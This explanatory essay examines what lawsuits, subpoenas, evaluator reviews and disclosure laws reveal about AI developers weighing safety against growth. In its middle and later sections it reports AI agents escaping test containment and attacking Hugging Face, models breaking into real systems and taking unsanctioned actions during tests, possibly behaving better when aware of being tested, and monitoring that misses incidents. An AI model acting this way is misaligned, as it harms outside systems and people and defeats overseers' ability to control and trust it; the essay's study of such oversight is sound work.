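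The suits against companies that make only AI products have revealed much less. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. A family suing over a chatbot may already have the full exchange, whereas a family suing Instagram has to ask the company what its algorithm showed their child. Such transcripts can be very strong evidence of what the product did, but they don't show what its makers discussed.

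The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If that is right, OpenAI had software that could detect the danger, and the question is why it didn't end the conversations or alert anyone. But an automatic flag doesn't show that any employee knew. A log of who received such flags, or a record of managers deciding what the system should do with them, would make the evidence much stronger. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week to launch the model before a Google event. That would be a direct trade of safety for growth, and a launch review could confirm or refute it.

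OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That count does little to resolve the dispute, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a harmful conversation.

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024, brought an earlier case against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Her complaint, too, relied heavily on his conversations. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026, so the companies' internal discussions did not come out at trial. By then Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats with its characters. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe for children, Tech Policy Press reported. States obtained much of the best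 evidence against Meta only after years of discovery.

### California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, the claim New Mexico won against Meta.

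The complaint's first paragraph states that all its facts are "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client has reason to think true but does not know firsthand. Even so, some statements in the introduction clearly have a firmer basis than others.

| What California says | Basis given in the introduction |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office |
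| OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages | The state's own dealings with OpenAI |
| OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks | No record named |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | No record named |
| OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety | No record named |

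The admission about 80 losses of control is the most important new fact, but its meaning depends on what counts as a loss of control and on the number of tests. The term might cover both an agent that opens a web page it was told to avoid and one that breaks into another company's servers. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would suggest that containment hardly worked, while eighty in ten million would suggest that it nearly always did, though even then a single failure could be very serious. OpenAI presumably has a dated list of the incidents. If many came before July, the list would be strong evidence that the company had been warned.

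The phrase "ignored or missed" could mean that engineers saw the signs and carried on despite knowing of the danger, or that they never saw the signs because monitoring was poor. California also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which fits only the first reading. OpenAI's statement that it heard of the attack from the victim fits the second better, but still reflects poorly on the company.

Other evidence supports parts of the state's account. The state says hundreds of agents took part, and the outside evaluator METR counted about 700. The state may have exaggerated another incident, in which it alleges that "swarms" of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's account of what seems to be the same episode, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, describes five agents building on the work of others.

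California also emphasizes that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. There can be an innocent reason for this, since testers who want to know whether a model can break into computers will learn little if its safeguards block the attempt. But more dangerous models need better containment, so the important decision is whether to run a particular test in a particular environment. Starting a test can be as consequential for an AI developer as launching a product, and a researcher should look for the same records, showing who proposed the test, what risks they listed, how much more time or computing power stronger isolation would have required, and who approved it.

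None of those records is in the introduction. The state blames OpenAI, which it accuses of stonewalling. A firm may resist a subpoena to hide wrongdoing, protect trade secrets or keep attack methods from hackers, so the thin response is only weak evidence about what the missing files contain. The lawsuit gives California a second way to obtain the files. The Senate investigation of OpenAI, which International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported in September, is a third.

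### Missing messages and deleted chats

AI companies have repeatedly accused one another of losing evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told a court that xAI, which was suing it for trying to stifle competition, had engaged in "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. OpenAI said xAI had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete conversations, even while xAI was planning to sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reported the filing. The antitrust case was still running in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

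This accusation comes from OpenAI, xAI's opponent in the case, which gains if the court believes it. If it is true, it matters well beyond competition law, because OpenAI said the tools carried messages about "every aspect of xAI's business", which would include the safety of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A lack of alarming messages in xAI's files would then be very weak evidence that none were sent, as with Google's disappearing chats.

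In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported that Kim says his attempts to put guardrails on the chatbot's development made him a target for the company's leaders. Employment suits are a useful source of safety documents because a fired employee knows which warnings to ask for and who received them. If Kim sent his warnings through a tool that deletes messages, the case may depend on conflicting testimony.

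In July 2026 The New York Times and other news organizations asked a judge to punish OpenAI, which they accused of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes the request, not a ruling on it.

OpenAI's best-known denial concerns a 2024 accusation by the Times that it destroyed data on a machine the newspaper's lawyers were using to search OpenAI's records. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that nobody lost any actual data. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't answer the 2026 accusation about chat logs. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

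The Times wanted OpenAI to keep all conversation logs indefinitely, including those users had deleted. OpenAI fought this, citing privacy. A company that honors its users' deletions destroys potential evidence every day, whether or not it has something to hide. To tell routine deletion from concealment, a court has to know whether OpenAI kept deleting conversations after it had a duty to stop, and whether the deleted conversations differed from those it kept.

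OpenAI eventually had to provide 20 million conversations with personal details removed, down from the 1.4 billion it says the Times first demanded. Lawyers are searching them for copied articles. A random sample of that size would also be excellent evidence on safety. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. But the court allowed access for the copyright case under tight controls, so nobody is likely to use the logs to study safety.

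OpenAI deleted book data taken from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and claimed that its internal discussions of the deletion were confidential legal advice. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that claim for most of the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Messages about why a firm deleted data can be more useful than the data itself, since anyone can download a pirated book but only the firm's staff know why they deleted it.

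### Scoring the AI record

The table scores each item from 0 to 3 on the evidence it adds. A 0 means no evidence, and a 1 means an allegation, an unnamed source, an inference or a general impression. A 2 means sworn testimony or a document with an important gap, and a 3 means a document that shows the point directly. "Knowledge" refers to knowledge of the harm or risk, and "decision" to a recorded choice about a safeguard. The scores are judgments, and adding them up would be a mistake because a firm could have known all about a risk and still had no remedy for it.

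| Item | Knowledge | Available remedy | Growth motive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati on skipping the safety board | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Campbell on the Bing test and the closed teams | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turley's and Hecht's messages (harm to publishers) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's chatbot rulebook | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| New Mexico's documents on Meta's AI characters | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The Raines' complaint against OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
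| California's complaint against OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kim's complaint against xAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of these items scores above 1 for growth motive, and none includes the two estimates needed for an exchange rate like the one for private Instagram accounts. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer might be a record of how many weeks a safety test would delay a launch, and what managers expected to lose in those weeks. It is still plausible that AI developers hurry because they are racing one another, and many of their employees think so.

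The documents disclosed by AI developers also include little research. Meta's files contained dozens of studies of its users, including a randomized experiment, but the AI lawsuits have not yet revealed an internal study of what happens to teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night. It is unclear whether the companies have done many such studies.

The two rows with the highest scores are both about Meta. It had been in litigation over children for years before it launched AI characters, so lawyers were already searching its files. The scores therefore don't show that Meta's chatbots are more dangerous than other companies'.

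Few internal documents have surfaced from most other developers. Google's best-known ones come from antitrust cases. Anthropic appears mainly in copyright disputes, and OpenAI says it was willing to hand over five million user conversations in one of them. The xAI material includes an accusation about deleted messages and a fired engineer's complaint. Almost none has come from Mistral, Amazon, or the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American plaintiffs would find it difficult to get internal records from a company in China, even if its models hurt people in the United States.

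## What fuller disclosure by AI developers could and could not reveal

AI developers probably have records of how much harm a safeguard would prevent and how much it would reduce growth, or could assemble the figures from separate files. Anyone who requests those records has to name them precisely, because the most useful ones are often dull, such as a test schedule or a spreadsheet of computing power.

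### Records to ask for

| Record | What would suggest that growth prevailed | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, with the date of each run | Managers had a bad result before they approved a release, and changed nothing | The test was faulty, or a better one came out clean |
| Launch reviews and written dissents | The person who decided accepted the risk and cited revenue or a rival | The dissenter's remedy would not have worked |
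| Time planned and allowed for testing | Managers cut the time after a rival announced a release | Testers finished early |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Managers granted nearly every exception that kept a launch on schedule | The rule was badly drafted, and staff met its purpose another way |
| Computing power and staff for safety | Managers moved promised resources to product work | The firm only relabeled the work |
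| Incident logs | The same failure recurred, and the fix waited until after a release | Staff got better at finding incidents |
| Drafts of published safety reports | Someone cut an accurate bad result to protect sales | The result was wrong, or would have helped attackers |

For an AI developer, "launch" should include release to its own staff. A company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and some models are never released publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before internal use, so records of those reviews should exist.

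A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing models and responding to given levels of risk. A firm with no binding rules will have no exceptions to disclose. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has complained that one of Anthropic's frameworks contains nothing binding on internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Where the rules are loose, requests for disclosure should cover how staff decided that a model was safe enough, as well as any exceptions.

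Readers can learn little from the length of a test without knowing its plan. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that it had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. That could be plenty for a check that relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, or far too short for a full evaluation. Disclosing the original schedule and any requests from testers for more time would help readers judge which was the case.

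Figures for computing power need a similar check. Suppose a developer cuts the share it gives to safety from 5% to 3% while its total computing power triples. Safety researchers then have 80% more computing power than before, though the share alone would suggest a cut. Anyone requesting these figures should ask for both the share and the amount, and ask what the firm counts as safety work.

An AI developer's incident log can include only the incidents the developer has found. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling files for METR. Anyone requesting a firm's incident records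 should therefore also ask how the firm searched for incidents.

Drafts can reveal changes in emphasis that are hard to spot in the final version. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but omitted the warning that the estimate might be wrong. The drafts would show whether someone removed that warning to protect confidential figures or to make the result look less alarming.

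Raw data can also expose simple mistakes. When METR checked Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). One wrong entry matters in a small survey, though it is more likely to be the result of carelessness than deceit.

### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

On August 20, 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena with 16 requests about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026) is in some respects a good model for disclosure. The state demanded every draft of each document, along with data on who last edited it and when. For anything destroyed, OpenAI had to name the person responsible and give the date and reason. It also had to list whatever it withheld as privileged and swear that it had concealed nothing.

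The requests cover the July tests, the safety measures around them, and any other case in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer system. They also cover concerns that OpenAI lacked adequate policies for safe testing. These records could show what the company knew before July and whether staff had proposed better containment.

The state was much less thorough about motive. In its 16 requests, it did not mention launch decisions, the time allowed for testing, the computing power or staff assigned to safety, or revenue. One request covers everything about the unreleased model involved in the attack. That might include the model's launch plans, but not those of other models. The state defined "relating to" so broadly that an email about hurrying the July tests would probably count, though a company-wide budget probably would not.

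Alabama also asked for incidents without asking how many tests OpenAI had run. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times has the same gap. A better request would add:

- The number of test runs each month in which agents could reach the internet, and the number of incidents in those runs.
- The original schedule for the July tests, every change to it, and the reasons.
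- Any estimate of the time, money or computing power that stronger isolation would have required.
- Every request for an exception to the safety framework since January 2025, with the reply.
- The share and amount of computing power and staff time given to safety each month, with definitions.

Several of Alabama's requests have no date limit, and one seeks all material relating "in any way" to tests of advanced hacking, so OpenAI could reasonably object to the volume. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed to another likely objection, which is that no request mentions Alabama consumers even though the state was using its consumer protection law.

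The riskiest request is for the names of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Investigators need witnesses, but the company would have to compile a list of its internal critics. In early August, 15 attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), had asked OpenAI to ensure that no whistleblower suffered for speaking up. A safer first request would be for the concerns themselves, with a job title and a code number in place of each name. The state could then seek particular names under a court's protection.

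OpenAI promised to publish its own review and had released a technical report by the end of August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praised some of the planned repairs but found a "distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture". An engineering report can explain how the agents escaped without identifying who approved the test or what those people had been told, so anyone requesting disclosure has to ask for those facts separately.

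### An invented launch

Imagine a developer preparing to release Heron, an AI agent that does office work on people's computers. Its safety framework forbids release if the agent uses passwords nobody gave it in more than 1% of test runs. An investigator obtains these records:

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| February 16 | Plan: six weeks of testing from March 2, release on April 27 |
| March 9 | A rival announces a similar agent for April 8 |
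| March 10 | An executive moves Heron's release to April 6 and cuts testing to four weeks |
| March 18 | Heron misuses passwords in 12 of 400 runs, or 3% |
| March 25 | With a new filter, it does so in 2 of 400 runs, or 0.5%, but the filter wrongly stops 8% of ordinary tasks |
| March 30 | Launch review: the head of safety recommends waiting until April 27 for a better filter or, failing that, using the present one |
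| March 31 | The chief executive grants an exception and drops the filter: "We can't feel slower than they do" |
| April 6 | Release. A draft safety report gave the 3%; the published one calls the behavior "rare" |

The March 18 test had 12 failures in 400 runs, so the true rate was likely between 1.6% and 5.2%, well above the limit. The filter's result is less certain because 2 failures in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.8%. A manager could honestly doubt that the filter was enough to meet the framework's limit, but that doubt would be a poor reason to release Heron without it.

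The launch review also contains estimates of the trade-off. Staff expected Heron to do five million tasks between April 6 and April 27 and to misuse a password once in every 10,000 tasks, far less often than in tests designed to elicit misuse. That would mean 500 incidents. Waiting would avoid all of them and cost $30 million in revenue, or $60,000 per incident. Releasing Heron on April 6 with the filter would cut the number to about 83 and cost $4 million, or roughly $9,600 per incident avoided.

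The company's refusal to use the filter is therefore much stronger evidence than its refusal to wait. Whether $9,600 is a reasonable price for preventing an incident depends on how much harm incidents cause. It may be too high if most incidents only involve opening a shared calendar. But if one in fifty involves emptying a bank account, the company declined to prevent each such theft for about $480,000, and it would need to explain why it thought its customers should bear that risk.

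The investigator still has to rule out innocent explanations. If the executive had moved the release on March 5, the rival's announcement could not have been the reason. If engineers had shown that the filter sometimes prevented users from stopping Heron, dropping it might have been the safer choice. Neither is true here, and the chief executive gave competition as the reason in the note, so on these records growth took priority over safety.

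The word "rare" in the published report fairly describes one incident in 10,000 tasks, but it conceals that Heron failed the company's own test. The records also don't prove that customers were harmed, since the 500 incidents are a forecast. If logs later recorded only 40, customers were luckier than staff expected, but the chief executive still based the decision on the March estimates.

### Harms that developers can count

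Investigators could analyze much of the harm from chatbots this way. A developer can count how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who mention suicide, and it can test a safeguard on a random half of users to see how many stop using the product. Investigators would face the same difficulties as with Instagram, including doubts about what caused a teenager's distress, but the company could supply data on both the dangerous advice and the users lost to the safeguard.

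Developers have no such count for a catastrophe that has never happened. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad or worse. If the search missed nothing, the rate of further incidents of that kind was probably below one in 160 million transcripts. At a rate near that limit, another 481 million transcripts could still contain about three more. The limit also applies only to similar models doing similar work.

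The search may also have missed incidents. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but four is a small sample. A search that misses half of all incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four.

A deeper problem with tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported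 that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

If the model behaved well because it was aware of being tested, the company's files would contain a clean result that staff sincerely believed. Full disclosure would then show that they had acted in good faith, but not that the model was safe. Tests can also be too easy. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

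Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she warns that a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the tests. Employees' fears could also mislead. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on the "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. This is good evidence that informed people were worried, but their forecast could be wrong.

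For rare disasters, then, the records are better for judging a firm's conduct than for measuring the danger. An investigator can find out whether managers followed their own rules, answered the strongest warning they received and gave testers the time they asked for, but a firm could do all of this and still misjudge how dangerous its model is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited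 capability becomes less reassuring as models improve.

They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A correct conclusion can rest on a weak argument, so readers of a safety report should assess the two separately. METR had made a similar point about the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but relied partly on evidence from outside the report.

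The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But it could have disclosed that the monitoring was weaker without publishing those details.

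METR's review was also limited. It was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR said that its conclusions had not been changed.

### Redactions for security and trade secrets

METR had much better access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But readers saw less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

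Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because a method that speeds up one developer could speed up all of them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell from the stated reason alone which concern led to a given redaction.

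The subject of the redactions also matters, because outsiders can't fully check a judgment about whether a company has reached its own early-warning threshold if most of the best evidence is secret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

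People requesting information can avoid some of these disputes by choosing carefully what they ask for. They can ask for the safety team's share of computing power and an index that sets the first month at 100, rather than the total used for a training run. They can ask when a safeguard failed, how severe the failure was, who learned of it and when the firm fixed it, without asking for the prompt that defeated the safeguard. The firm should describe what it redacts and explain why, and an outsider should be able to check a sample of the redactions against the originals.

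### What each channel yields

| Channel | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Emails, drafts and sworn answers about past decisions | Anything unrelated to the claims; results take years |
| Whistleblowers | Early warning, including of concealment | Files the person could not open |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports to the state | The trade-off behind a launch |
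| New York's RAISE Act | Faster incident reports | The same |
| Illinois's audit law | A regular check by outsiders | Decisions made before audits begin |
| Outside evaluators | Expert judgment of private evidence | Whatever the firm withholds |
| Firms' own reports | Failures nobody else could have found | Failures the firm missed or left out |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as the first in any state.

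How much these laws reveal depends on how they define their terms. Under California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. An attack that only steals data, like the one on Hugging Face, might not qualify on that ground. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. Firms can redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years, so an investigator can ask specifically for the unredacted copy.

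SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A finance manager who calculated the cost of delaying a launch may have the best evidence of motive but no protection under this law. Other laws may protect the manager.

Evaluators can compare firms even where lawyers have obtained few internal documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. So heavy redaction isn't inevitable, although the pilot addressed different questions from the November exercise.

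Critics doubt that evaluators can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR itself disclosed the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff. Its published criticisms suggest that the ties have not silenced it. But its access depends on Anthropic, which presented the arrangement as its own commitment in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Meta's auditor, by contrast, is backed by a court-approved settlement.

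Firms' own reports sometimes disclose failures that no outsider could have discovered. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier (software that looks for dangerous requests) that it had not noticed at the time (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and that, in one episode, it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Readers can generally believe such admissions because a company has little reason to invent failures. But they can't conclude that a rival that reports fewer failures has had fewer.

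### Candor and the reason to act

The main argument against wider disclosure is that people stop writing honestly when they expect strangers to read their words. A tester who fears seeing "this could be a disaster" in a newspaper may warn a manager aloud instead, leaving no record that anyone can check later. Leaks seem to have changed how Meta's staff worded their research, though there is little evidence on whether the leaks led staff to do less of it. A loss of candor could do more harm at an AI developer, which depends on its staff to notice dangers that nobody outside could see.

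The opposing argument is that managers have less reason to fix problems they expect nobody to discover. Anthropic provides some evidence for this. It had already searched for incidents and published three, and it found the fourth because it was preparing to show transcripts to METR. Its staff might have found the incident anyway, but the prospect of an outside reader led them to look where they hadn't before. The company then searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as it had the first time.

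That example supports private inspection more than publication, since METR's staff could read the transcripts without publishing them. But private inspection works only if someone can act on the findings. If an evaluator can neither publish the evidence nor stop a release, the firm can ignore the criticism.

The two concerns conflict less if disclosure rules treat different records differently. Candor matters most in chats and first drafts, which are weak evidence of what a firm decided. Test results, schedules, exceptions and launch decisions are better evidence, and staff have to write them down to run the company. A rule could require firms to disclose these formal records routinely, with a delay where needed for security, and leave chats and drafts to courts and investigators with a specific reason to ask. Managers might respond by making the formal record bland and deciding everything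 in conversation. That would be harder if the person who approves a release had to give a signed answer to each written dissent.
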